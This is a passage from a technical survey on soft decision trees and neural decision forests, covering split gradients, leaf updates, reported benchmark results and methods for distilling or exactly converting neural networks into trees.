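and the forest averages the predictions of its trees. The formula has no inverse temperature, since the network can sharpen a split simply by making fₙ larger.

In the 2017 soft tree, each split has its own filter over the raw pixels. In a neural forest, the splits share all the layers below them, so changing one early convolutional filter changes the input to every split. Sharing layers makes the splits far more flexible but harder to interpret. According to *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025), soft forests often lose the exact symbolic structure of ordinary trees.

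### The gradient at a split

For an input whose correct class is y, the loss is

L = −log P(y | x)

This is the averaged-prediction loss from the previous section, with plain labels as targets. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the network's weights is the slope of the loss with respect to each fₙ, multiplied by the slope of fₙ with respect to the weights. Ordinary backpropagation computes the second slope, so only the first depends on the tree.

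To find it, Kontschieder and colleagues compute how much each leaf contributed to the probability of the correct class:

A_ℓ = μ_ℓ(x) π_ℓy / P(y | x)

These shares add up to 1 over the whole tree. The share of a split node is the sum of the shares of the leaves below it. The slope at split n is then

∂L/∂fₙ = dₙ A_right − (1 − dₙ) A_left

where A_left and A_right are the shares of its two children.

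Take a tree with one split, which sends an input left with probability 0.6. The left leaf gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the right leaf gives it 0.2. The tree's probability for the correct class is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The left leaf supplied 0.54 of that, a share of 0.87, and the right leaf supplied 0.08, a share of 0.13. The slope is

0.6 × 0.13 − 0.4 × 0.87 ≈ −0.27

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises f and sends more of the input left, towards the better leaf. If f itself rose by 0.27, the probability of going left would rise from 0.6 to 0.66, and the probability of the correct class from 0.62 to 0.66.

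Since A_left and A_right add up to the node's own share Aₙ, the slope can also be written as

∂L/∂fₙ = Aₙ × (dₙ − A_left / Aₙ)

The bracket compares the share of the input that the node sends left with the share of the node's contribution to the correct answer that came from the left. In the example, these shares are 0.60 and 0.87. The slope is zero when they match. The factor Aₙ makes the correction small at nodes that contributed little to the correct answer.

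Computing the slopes in a larger tree takes only one pass from the leaves to the root. In the two-level tree from the first section, the leaves gave class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, from left to right, and the all-leaf average for A was 0.258. If A is the correct class, the leaves' shares are 0.488, 0.047, 0.186 and 0.279. Adding these in pairs gives the shares of the two lower nodes, and those two shares give the slope at the root.

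| Node | Probability of going left | Share of left child | Share of right child | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left child of the root | 0.7 | 0.488 | 0.047 | −0.11 |
| Right child of the root | 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.279 | −0.14 |
| Root | 0.2 | 0.535 | 0.465 | −0.33 |

All three slopes are negative, so a descent step sends more of the input left at every node. The root has the steepest slope because it sends only 20% of the input to the side that supplied 53% of the correct answer's probability. The calculation at each node needs only the shares of its two children, so the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

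This loss can also correct some confident mistakes that the per-leaf loss barely corrects. Suppose a node sends an input left with probability 0.999, but the left leaf gives the correct class a probability of only 0.0001, while the right leaf gives it 0.9. Although the right leaf receives only a thousandth of the input, it supplies 90% of the correct class's total probability. The slope is therefore about 0.9, against 0.009 under the per-leaf loss. If the left leaf instead gives the correct class 0.2, the slopes are only 0.0035 and 0.0015, and the node is stuck under either loss.

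### Solving for the leaves

Frosst and Hinton's tree learns its leaves by gradient descent, like its filters. Kontschieder and colleagues instead hold the routing fixed and solve for the leaves. With fixed routing, the loss is a convex function of the leaf probabilities, which means that any minimum is a global one. They start every leaf with the uniform distribution and repeat this update:

new π_ℓy = (1 / Z_ℓ) × the sum of A_ℓ over all training inputs of class y

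Z_ℓ makes the leaf's probabilities add up to 1. At every leaf, each training input adds weight to its own class, equal to the leaf's share of the probability the tree assigns to that class. These shares depend on the current leaf values, so the update must be repeated several times. Twenty rounds were enough in all the paper's experiments.

For example, suppose a tree with one split is trained on three inputs. Two belong to class A and go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and the third belongs to class B and goes left with probability 0.2.

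| Round | Left leaf's probability of A | Right leaf's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

When all the leaves are uniform, each leaf's share is its path probability, so the first round sets each leaf to the average of the labels, weighted by path probability. That average minimizes the per-leaf loss, but later rounds move away from it. In the limit, the right leaf's probability for class A goes to zero, even though 40% of one class A input goes there.

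The leaf update has no step size to tune, because an exact formula gives the new leaf values. *Deep Differentiable Random Forests for Age Estimation* derives the formula by replacing the loss with a simpler function that equals the loss at the current leaf values and is never below it. The update moves to the minimum of this function. This cannot raise the loss, because the loss at the new values is at most that minimum, which is at most the current loss. Kontschieder and colleagues state that every update strictly lowers the loss until the leaves stop changing. The starting probabilities only have to be positive, because the update multiplies the current value and a zero would remain zero.

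Solving for the leaves probably also helps with neglected branches, whose leaves barely change under gradient descent. The direct update divides by Z_ℓ, which removes most of the effect of a small path probability, so a neglected leaf can immediately fit the few inputs that reach it. This may be one reason why Kontschieder and colleagues' loss needs no balance penalty, although they don't test the idea.

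This scheme would need little change to learn from soft targets. The trees in *Label Distribution Learning Forests* (2017) have the same sigmoid splits but learn from a distribution over the classes for each input instead of one correct class. A teacher's class probabilities are such a distribution, so the same kind of forest could serve as a student.

### Alternating between the network and the leaves

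Training repeats two steps for a set number of epochs, or passes through the training data:

1. Hold the network fixed, compute the path probabilities for the whole training set, and solve for the leaves.
2. Hold the leaves fixed, go through the training set in small batches, and take one gradient step on the network's weights for each batch.

Kontschieder and colleagues estimate the leaf distributions from all the training data because a poor estimate strongly affects the predictions. The network has too many weights to solve for directly, so they train it on batches as usual. The leaf distributions go out of date as the routing changes during an epoch, so the next epoch begins by solving for them again, starting from uniform distributions.

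Each tree in a forest has its own leaves and its own outputs from the last layer, but all the trees can share the layers below. For each batch, Kontschieder and colleagues pick one tree at random and take the gradient step for that tree alone. With ten trees, the shared layers change on every batch, while the weights that drive a given tree's splits change on about one batch in ten. They compare this to dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Updating one tree also takes less computation than updating all ten.

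Training the trees separately and then averaging their predictions is reasonable, because the log-loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the trees' separate losses. If two trees assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average, 0.6, has a loss of 0.51, while the mean of their separate losses is 0.65. But separate training doesn't directly reward different mistakes, so differences between the trees have to come from their random starting weights, the batches each tree receives and, in some experiments, random subsets of features.

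### Results with and without a deep network

Kontschieder and colleagues first tested shallow forests, in which each split is a weighted sum of the input features, with no hidden layers. They compared these with published results for alternating decision forests, an earlier method that also trains trees against a loss for the whole forest. The errors are averages over ten runs, and the sizes are for the shallow neural forests.

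| Data set | Trees (depth) | Alternating decision forest: error | Shallow neural forest: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| G50c | 50 (5) | 18.71% | 17.4% |
| Letter | 70 (10) | 3.52% | 2.92% |
| USPS | 100 (10) | 5.59% | 5.01% |
| MNIST | 80 (10) | 2.71% | 2.8% |
| Char74k | 200 (12) | 16.67% | 16.04% |

The improvements on Letter, USPS and Char74k were statistically significant. On Letter, which involves recognizing 26 letters from 16 measurements, the gain was about 24 fewer errors on 4,000 test examples. Each tree used only eight randomly chosen measurements. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the shallow forest was slightly worse.

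Kontschieder and colleagues then put a forest of ten trees of depth 5 on top of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for digits. The network's error on MNIST was 0.9% with its ordinary softmax layer and 0.7% with the forest, or about 90 and 70 errors on the 10,000 test images. The paper doesn't report how much these results varied over repeated runs, so some of the difference may be chance. The convolutional features matter far more than the forest here, since the shallow forest, which lacks them, made about 280 errors.

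Shen, Wang and Wang (2020) later reached a similar conclusion in *Growing Deep Forests Efficiently with Soft Routing and Learned Connectivity*. They stacked three layers of 15 soft trees each, passing the outputs of one layer to the next along with the original image. Their two versions scored 98.3% and 98.6% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.65% for a convolutional network. They attribute the gap to the lack of an effective feature extractor such as convolutional filters.

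In 2015, Kontschieder and colleagues ran their largest test on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's five best guesses. They started with GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time that has three softmax layers at different depths. They added some connections, which gave a baseline error of 10.02%, and then replaced each softmax layer with ten trees of depth 15. This thirty-tree version had an error of 7.84%. Combining seven such models reduced the error to 6.38%, compared with 6.67% for the best published GoogLeNet result, which used seven models and 144 crops of each image.

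Kontschieder and colleagues credit the drop from 10.02% to 7.84% to the forests because they were the only architectural difference. But the training also differed. The baseline learned from batches of 50 images, while the forest version learned from batches of 100,000 on a cluster of 12 machines, for 1,000 epochs. The baseline therefore took about 24,000 gradient steps per epoch, while the forest version took roughly 12,000 in its whole run. They don't report how many epochs the baseline trained for, so the forest version may have seen each image many more times. They also changed the leaf update to solve only for the selected tree's leaves, using only the current batch, which they say had a regularizing effect.

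The forests are also far larger than ordinary softmax layers. If a depth of 15 means 15 levels of tests, the thirty trees have nearly a million splits, each with 500 inputs, and store about 980 million leaf probabilities. The 7.84% is an average over three forests, and Kontschieder and colleagues don't say whether the baseline averages its three softmax layers too. The experiment shows that a forest could replace the softmax layers of a large network without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the trees.

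Later work hasn't always included the comparison that would settle this. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Decision Forest for Acoustic Scene Classification*, put 100 trees of depth 10 on a four-block convolutional network that identifies places, such as a park or a metro station, from ten-second recordings. Accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 73.9% for the best earlier method they list. But they took the other methods' figures from published papers and didn't train their own network with a softmax layer. With five trees, accuracy fell to 72.8%, so at least the number of trees seems to matter. On a second set of recordings, the forest reached 88.9%, well below a pre-trained model's 95.7%.

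### How the routing became nearly hard

During ImageNet training, Kontschieder and colleagues plotted histograms of the routing probabilities of all splits for all validation images. After 100 epochs, many probabilities were still not close to 0 or 1. After 1,000 epochs, they had clustered near those two values. The leaf distributions also became more concentrated on a few classes. Kontschieder and colleagues conclude that each image ends up in a small number of leaves, so most paths would not need evaluating at test time.

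The loss doesn't directly reward hard routing, but training on plain labels encourages it, as in the two-leaf example of the previous section. A deep network is also flexible enough to route most images firmly. A teacher's soft targets would probably weaken this effect.

However, the histograms are weaker evidence than they look. If the routing is nearly hard, an image follows about 15 of the more than 32,000 splits in each tree. Nearly all the values in the histograms therefore come from splits that the image hardly reaches, so they have almost no effect on its prediction. Weighting each value by the path probability of its node would show how firm the routing is at the splits that do affect the prediction. Small uncertainties also compound over 15 levels. If every split on the main path sends 99% of its input along that path, the final leaf gets 86% of the original input, but at 95% per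 split it gets only 46%.

Even perfectly hard routing would save little computation. Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Forests, Convolutional Networks and the Models in-Between*, note that the combined model needs at least as much computation to run as the original network, because the convolutional layers account for most of it and still process every image in full. They propose splitting those layers into branches as well. When they turned just the last layer of a trained network into a small tree, they could cut that layer's computation to about a quarter while adding less than one percentage point of error.

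### Distilling into and out of forests

A forest can also be the student, as in *TNT*, where Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that a single soft tree may be too small to hold what a deep network has learned. They use boosting, in which each new tree learns to correct the errors left by the trees before it, and the prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs. They train the soft trees with a loss that combines the squared distances to the teacher's output and to the true label.

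They tested this on predicting deaths in intensive care from hospital records (MIMIC-III), clicks on advertisements (Criteo) and stock rankings (NASDAQ). For deaths and clicks, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For stocks, they used mean squared error, where lower is better. In the table, the teacher is a network that takes its input from a set of ordinary boosted trees, while the students use the original features.

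| Model | Hospital deaths: AUROC | Clicks: AUROC | Stocks: squared error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.8949 | 0.8136 | 3.43 |
| Boosted soft trees, taught | 0.8916 | 0.8079 | 3.64 |
| Boosted CART trees, taught | 0.8694 | 0.8044 | 3.78 |
| Boosted CART trees, untaught | 0.7883 | 0.7889 | 5.72 |

The soft trees performed almost as well as their teacher and better than the CART trees on all three tasks. Learning from the teacher also made a large difference to the CART trees. But Li and colleagues didn't train the soft trees without a teacher on these data sets, so the table can't show how much the soft trees gained from distillation. They also report no fidelity figures.

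*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) describes distilling large pre-trained models for tabular data into ordinary boosted trees that run on a CPU, and calls tree-based students less studied than neural ones. The teachers take labelled examples as part of their input, so a teacher could simply repeat the label of an example it has been given. To prevent this, the method collects the teacher's prediction for each training example from a run that leaves that example out. The tree students kept their teachers' calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) reasonably well, while small neural students did not.

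Distillation can also turn a forest into a single soft tree. In *EDIT*, Yoo and Sael (2019) train a soft tree with eight levels of tests. Its training targets are the average of the true labels and the class probabilities from a random forest of 100 hard trees. They print Frosst and Hinton's loss with its outer logarithm, but their description of each leaf as an independent classifier matches the per-leaf version. They also remove branches that receive little of the data during training and set many of the weights in each split to zero.

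On eight public data sets, the resulting trees had 6.4 to 498.4 times fewer parameters than the forests, with what Yoo and Sael call "a minor loss of classification accuracy". They show the accuracies only in plots. Their parameter count excludes the leaves and treats each split in a hard tree as one parameter, although such a split needs both a feature and a threshold. On two data sets, the soft trees were smaller than single hard trees, but those hard trees had no depth limit and grew to depths of 27 and 38.

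Yoo and Sael's experiments don't isolate the effect of the teacher. Their simplest distilled tree also has its weaker branches removed, while the soft tree they compare it with is neither distilled nor pruned. Any difference in accuracy could come from either change.

This kind of compression doesn't require soft routing. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2020) describes distilling forests of 100 trees into one hard tree using soft labels. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an algorithm that converts a random forest into the smallest single hard tree that gives the same answer on every possible input. But the paper also reports that these trees contain many regions that reproduce the forest's behaviour without helping to classify the data. A student that copies its teacher exactly must include these regions, which make the tree longer to read.

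## How much accuracy does a tree lose relative to its teacher?

Frosst and Hinton report accuracy on the MNIST digits, the Letter data and Connect4. Connect4 contains positions from the board game, and the task is to predict whether player 1 wins, player 2 wins or they tie.

| Data set | Levels of tests | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
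| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |

Distillation improved the tree's accuracy every time. On MNIST, the label-trained tree was 4.76 percentage points less accurate than the teacher, and distillation closed 2.31 points of that gap, or about 49%. On Letter, it closed 3.0 of 17.9 points, or about 17%.

The distilled tree lost much less accuracy on MNIST than on Letter, but the ratio of its errors to its teacher's was similar. On MNIST, the tree misclassified 3.24% of the 10,000 test images and its teacher 0.79%, a ratio of about 4.1. On Letter, the error rates were 19.0% and 4.1%, a ratio of about 4.6. For comparison, a tree trained on the MNIST labels misclassified 5.55% of the test images.

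Neither calculation is possible for Connect4 without the teacher's accuracy. Frosst and Hinton compare their tree with earlier decision trees trained by gradient descent, which reached 76.50% at the same depth and 77.45% at a depth of 20. At equal depth, the distilled tree is 4.10 points more accurate than the earlier trees. The soft tree trained on labels is 2.13 points more accurate than them, so about half of the distilled tree's advantage does not come from the teacher.

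Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies put limits on it. If the Letter tree copied all of its teacher's mistakes, it would still disagree with the teacher on the 14.9% of inputs that only the tree got wrong. If the two never made a mistake on the same input, they would disagree on 23.1%. The tree's fidelity on Letter was therefore between 76.9% and 85.1%. The same reasoning gives a range of 95.97% to 97.55% on MNIST. Anyone using the Letter tree to study its teacher would be studying a model that gives a different answer for at least one letter in seven.

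"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" reports one figure for each model, with no spread over repeated runs. The choice of test images can't explain the gain from distillation on MNIST, because with 10,000 images it typically shifts each tree's accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, since soft decision trees can get stuck in different local optima. The phrase "at most 94.45%" suggests that this figure is the best result from several settings. None of the three data sets contains photographs, so the results don't show how large the gap between tree and teacher becomes on harder images.

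### Do later studies find the same gap?

Later studies usually change the student, the task or both, so they can check the general pattern but not the 2017 figures themselves.

Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, distilled convolutional networks into ordinary hard trees. They ran the training data through the network and recorded its logits, the class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. They then used CART to grow a tree that predicted all the scores at once, with each leaf storing the average scores of its training examples. A softmax turned those averages into class probabilities. On two data sets, the distilled trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than ordinary trees of the same depth. That range includes the gains of two to three points in the 2017 results, so a tree doesn't seem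 to need soft routing to benefit from a teacher.

Distillation can also leave a large gap when the student isn't a tree. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* uses a student built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, which learns both the gates and the wiring between them. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. On Letter, the student scored 72.63% when trained on labels and 75.46% with the best of four distillation methods, while its teacher scored 97.00%. Distillation closed about 12% of the gap, not far from the soft tree's 17%.

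That study's results on 20 data sets also suggest that the 2017 record of three gains out of three was a little lucky. The best of the four distillation methods beat the label-trained student on 17 sets, but this count uses whichever method had the best test score on each set. The method behind the paper's headline results, which searches for all the settings together, improved the student on ten sets and made it worse on eight. On three sets, the best distilled student beat its teacher, though on one of them the label-trained student did just as well. A restricted student can evidently do better than some teachers, though it clearly didn't on Letter.

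*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) compared a soft tree with a network of nearly the same size. Moayyedi and Yang wanted to find maintenance rules for bridges, but they first tested the models on an artificial classification problem with two input features and four classes, separated by curved and slanted boundaries. The two features determined every label exactly, so the data contained no noise. There were 6,000 training points and 2,000 test points.

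| Model | Size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tree, axis-aligned splits | up to 15 tests | 57.10% |
| Hard tree, oblique splits | up to 15 tests | 59.75% |
| Soft tree | 63 tests, 445 parameters | 90.35% |
| Neural network | two hidden layers of 18 units, 472 parameters | 97.80% |

The soft tree was wrong on 9.65% of the test points and the network on 2.20%, so in terms of errors Moayyedi and Yang are generous in describing the tree as nearly as capable. The ratio of 4.4 falls between the two ratios from 2017, but this may be a coincidence, because the soft tree here learned from the labels and had no teacher.

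The comparison with the hard trees is less informative because those trees had at most a quarter as many tests, which greedy algorithms chose one at a time. Moayyedi and Yang gradually sharpened a soft tree during training and then made its routing all-or-nothing. The resulting hard oblique tree had 63 tests and scored 91.80%. So hard oblique trees can do well on this problem, and the 59.75% is probably due to small size and greedy fitting.

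### When the student has to act

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) applied soft-tree distillation to policies learned through reinforcement learning, to make the policies easier to interpret. When a tree that copies a policy chooses the wrong action, it changes the situation in which it has to choose the next one, whereas a digit classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next image.

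Suppose a tree chooses a wrong action 1% of the time in situations its teacher would reach. If its mistakes had no later effects, it would average one wrong action in 100 steps. But a mistake can take it into situations its teacher never visited, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and in that worst case the expected number of wrong actions rises from 1 to about 37.

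Under the same worst-case assumption, the expected number of wrong actions rises from 0.53 over 10 steps to 1.97 over 20. Doubling the task length nearly quadruples the expected errors because there are twice as many chances to make the first mistake and about twice as many steps left to get wrong after it.

Most tasks are more forgiving than this. If the tree can get back on course after a wrong action, it makes about three wrong actions in 100 steps. Many disagreements with the teacher do no harm, since the teacher may have scored the two actions almost equally. A few can do serious harm, such as pushing a cart the wrong way when the pole on it is about to fall. Fidelity on recorded situations is therefore a poor guide to the tree's performance, and the tree has to be tested by letting it act.

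Distilled controllers typically perform worse than the original networks, according to Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports compact tree programs that "match oracles" on a diverse set of sequential decision tasks. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes metrics for judging how well hard trees, soft trees and other substitutes match the network they replace, though Chang and colleagues say that finding good measures of the match is still an open problem.

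The bridge study also includes a control task in which a soft tree did about as well as a network. Each year, a policy takes the proportion of a bridge's steel girders in each of four conditions, from good to bad, and outputs one of five actions: do nothing, maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace. Its score is the cost of these actions plus the risk of failure, discounted over 200 years. Moayyedi and Yang trained one policy as a network and another as a soft tree. They gave the tree about twice as many parameters to compensate for its weaker performance in classification.

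Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the network's average cost was 1,541 units and the tree's was 1,577, or 2.4% higher. Costs varied widely with the bridge's starting condition (the standard deviation was more than 600), so this difference could be due to chance unless both policies faced the same starting conditions.

The tree had two advantages here that a distilled tree usually lacks. First, it learned by acting, so its training included the consequences of its own mistakes. Second, the task was simple enough for one weighted sum to nearly solve it, which left a network little room to do better. After Moayyedi and Yang hardened and pruned the tree, only one test remained, which chooses repair or maintenance from a weighted sum of the proportions of girders in the two best conditions. This one-test policy cost 1,594. In a further comparison, it also beat two conventional optimization methods,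 whose policies cost 1,759 and 2,133.

### Where the accuracy goes

On MNIST, the label-trained and distilled trees have the same form and number of parameters, so the 2.31-point difference between them must come from the distilled tree's better parameter values. Because an eight-level tree can score at least 96.76%, its form can account for at most the remaining 2.45 points of the gap to the teacher. By the same reasoning, the tree's form can account for at most 14.9 points of the gap on Letter.

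Part of the limit on a tree's accuracy comes from its leaves. If it predicts using only the most probable leaf, an eight-level tree can give only 256 different outputs, and all the images assigned to a leaf get the same class. If a leaf receives 70 images of a 4 and 30 of a 9, it classifies them all as 4 and gets 30 wrong, because the tree has no further splits to separate them. On Letter, the tree has 512 leaves for 26 letters, so on average it has fewer than 20 per letter to cover all the ways of drawing it.

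Averaging over all the leaves lets the output vary among inputs that share the same most probable leaf. Frosst and Hinton found this only marginally more accurate than using that leaf alone, so relying on a single leaf at prediction time probably explains little of the lost accuracy. Having too few well-placed regions seems more important.

The splits also limit the tree's accuracy, because each one compares a weighted sum of the raw input with a constant. Suppose a split's filter has positive weights in one column of pixels and negative weights two columns to the right. A vertical stroke in the positive column sends the image to the right branch. If the digit moves two pixels to the right, the stroke lands on the negative weights and the image goes to the left branch. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position and combines the results, so it can detect the stroke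 in either place. The tree needs more splits for each position.

The shallow neural forest from the previous section also had linear splits on raw pixels, and even with 80 trees of depth 10 it made about 280 errors on MNIST, compared with 79 for Frosst and Hinton's convolutional teacher. On Letter, a forest of the same kind had an error of 2.92%, lower than the teacher ensemble's 4.1%. Linear splits are therefore a plausible cause of the remaining accuracy loss on MNIST, but on Letter the loss comes more from using a single tree.

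A shortage of data affects the lower nodes most. In an eight-level MNIST tree, each node in the bottom row has 785 weights and biases but only about 470 training images to learn them from, even if the splits above it are balanced. Frosst and Hinton note that soft trees typically start to overfit with fewer total parameters than networks do, and they attribute this to the lower nodes' shortage of data.

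The total number of parameters explains much less. The tree has 202,735 parameters, made up of 200,175 weights and biases in the internal nodes and ten class scores at each of the 256 leaves. A network with one hidden layer of 255 units has exactly the same total, since each hidden unit has 784 weights and a bias, and each of the ten outputs has 255 weights and a bias. With one hidden unit per internal node, the totals match for any number of inputs and classes, because a tree always has one more leaf than it has internal nodes.

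The network combines the outputs of all 255 hidden units for every image, while the tree's most-probable-leaf prediction depends only on the eight filters along that image's path, or about 3% of the weights in its internal nodes. The artificial problem in the bridge study shows the effect on accuracy when the two models are nearly equal in size, with the network reaching 97.80% and the tree 90.35%.

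Moayyedi and Yang attribute that difference to the shape of the models. They point out that the soft tree's splits form one wide layer, and that wide, shallow networks are commonly thought to do worse than narrow, deep ones with the same number of parameters. They didn't train a network with one hidden layer of 63 units, which would have had exactly as many parameters as their tree and would have shown whether the missing depth or the tree structure caused the difference.

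Another possible explanation for the gap is how trees are trained. Chang and colleagues argue that networks may succeed as controllers because there are many techniques for regularizing them during training, which other models lack, and not necessarily because networks can represent more functions. If training is the main cause, better methods could close more of the gap without changing the tree. Distillation on MNIST partly supports this view, since changing only the training targets recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

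### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

For networks with ReLU units, which are common, a tree with linear splits can reproduce every answer. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The tree only has to determine which units are on (positive), because the network's remaining calculations are then linear.

A small example has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units:

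h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

The network answers A if h₁ − h₂ is greater than 0.5, and B otherwise. There are four combinations of on and off.

| Is x + y > 1? | Is x > y? | h₁ − h₂ | The answer is A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | never |
| no | yes | y − x, which is negative | never |
| yes | no | x + y − 1 | x + y > 1.5 |
| yes | yes | 2y − 1 | y > 0.75 |

The equivalent tree first tests whether x + y is greater than 1. If not, it outputs B. If so, it tests whether x is greater than y and then applies the matching test from the last column. The tree has four tests and five leaves, and it agrees with the network on every input.

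Deeper networks work the same way. Once the first hidden layer's on and off states are fixed, the weighted sums in the next layer are linear functions of the raw input, so each can become another oblique split. Finally, the tree compares the output scores to find the largest.

Chang and colleagues automate this conversion. At each node, their algorithm looks for a unit that could still be either on or off, given the tests higher up, and splits on it. If there is none, it looks for two outputs that could each still be the largest and splits on their difference. If only one output can win, it makes a leaf. It uses linear programming to check which cases are possible, and so avoids creating branches that no input could reach. (They call the results soft decision trees because each node contains a sigmoid, but a node sends an input right whenever the sigmoid exceeds 0.5. The trees are hard oblique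 trees.)

The difficulty is the tree's size. A network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of on and off units, and the tree may need a separate leaf for each. For some networks, no construction can merge most of these combinations.

Suppose a network has three inputs and three hidden units. Each unit outputs a different input if that input is positive, in which case the unit is on, and zero otherwise. The network answers A if the outputs add up to more than 1, and B otherwise. The boundary between A and B is x₁ = 1 when only the first unit is on, x₁ + x₂ = 1 when only the first two are on, and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 when all three are on. Each of the seven combinations with at least one unit on adds a flat piece to the boundary, and no two pieces lie in the same plane. A tree's answer can change only where the result of one of its tests changes, so an exact tree needs at least seven tests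 and eight leaves.

When a network of the same design has n inputs and n hidden units, a tree with linear splits needs at least 2^n leaves to match it exactly. That means at least 1,024 leaves for 10 hidden units and more than a million for 20, although the network remains tiny.

The growth is much slower when the input has few features. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer draws a line across a plane, and 32 lines can divide a plane into at most 529 regions, far fewer than the four billion combinations of 32 units. Chang and colleagues prove that their trees grow at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, whereas they say earlier exact conversions could grow exponentially. But the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs times the number of layers, and the bound doubles with every additional output.

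Chang and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems. MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, has two inputs, and CartPole, the pole-balancing task, has four. Every conversion took less than a minute, though the trees grew faster for CartPole. Proving that the controller would meet its goal was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network on MountainCar, and up to twice as fast on CartPole. They suggest using the tree for such proofs and leaving the network in control.

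For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, the bound is too large to be useful in practice. A single layer of 255 units on that many inputs can have all 2^255 combinations, a number with 77 digits. A tree of unlimited size can match its teacher perfectly, but a tree of eight levels has to approximate it.

### When a small tree is there to be found

Some networks may compute a simple function in a complicated way, and a small tree could reproduce these networks exactly. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when an algorithm can find such a tree efficiently. The paper defines error as one minus fidelity, so the error doesn't depend on the true labels. The algorithm must bring this error below a chosen level ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

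The main theorem about trees depends on several assumptions:

- Every input is a list of d binary values, and the output is 0 or 1.
- The network already computes a decision tree exactly, with s nodes and depth r. Each test in that tree looks at one input value.
- The algorithm can read the network's internal activations as well as its answers.
- For every path that starts at the root of the hidden tree, a fixed weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when an input satisfies all the conditions on the path, and 0 otherwise. The weights must not be too large.

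The last assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode important features of their input as linear functions of their activations. For example, if a path in the hidden tree requires the third input to be 1 and the seventh to be 0, some weighted sum of the activations has to indicate whether both are true.

The algorithm uses this to search for the tree one level at a time. For 100 inputs, it starts with the 200 possible single conditions, such as "input 3 is 1" and "input 3 is 0". For each, it fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the condition holds. It keeps the conditions that a probe can predict with small enough weights, extends each by one more condition, and tests the longer combinations in the same way. After reaching the depth of the tree, it uses dynamic programming to assemble the combinations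 it has kept into the tree that agrees best with the network.

Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of combinations can pass the test, which keeps the search feasible. The number is limited because a set of activations of bounded size can't represent too many different combinations with small weights. The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of activations, the size of the tree, the bounds on the weights and activations, 1/ε and 2^r. The factor 2^r is 256 for an eight-level tree but more than a million for a 20-level one. It disappears if all inputs are equally likely.

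This result requires access to the network's activations. An algorithm that can only query the network's outputs faces an NP-hard problem, even if the network computes a small tree. Frosst and Hinton's method combines the teacher's output probabilities with the true labels but does not use the activations, so it does not use the structure that the theorem relies on.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees of depth 2 to 5 with 100 binary inputs, training a five-layer network on each tree and then trying to recover the tree from the network. The most thorough search recovered a tree that was correct on all inputs in all 15 trials at depths 2 to 4 and in four of the five trials at depth 5. In the remaining trial, the recovered tree was correct on 97% of inputs. The deepest searches used about 540,000 probes, roughly 0.02% of the number needed to try every combination. These networks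 apparently encoded the paths linearly, but they are the most favourable case because they learned from data generated by a small tree.

The theorem doesn't apply to the 2017 experiments because it covers hard trees with axis-aligned splits, while the soft tree's splits combine hundreds of pixels. More importantly, there is no reason to think a convolutional network for digits computes a small tree, and Boix-Adserà says arbitrary networks shouldn't be expected to distil into simpler models.

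When no student can match the teacher exactly, the realistic aim is to get close to the best student available, which Boix-Adserà calls agnostic distillation. This can require many more examples than perfect distillation. If perfect distillation is possible, the number of examples needed, ignoring computing time, is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of failure. It doesn't depend on the size of either class of models. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the expression is about 300. The agnostic case has no such guarantee, and for some classes of models no finite number of examples is enough.

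Distilling a soft tree falls in the agnostic setting, and gradient descent may not find the best tree even when the data would identify it. The best eight-level tree could score at least the 96.76% already reached on MNIST. Without an upper limit, we can't tell how much of the remaining 2.45-point gap to the teacher a better training method could close.

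## Can a person follow the decisions of a soft tree?

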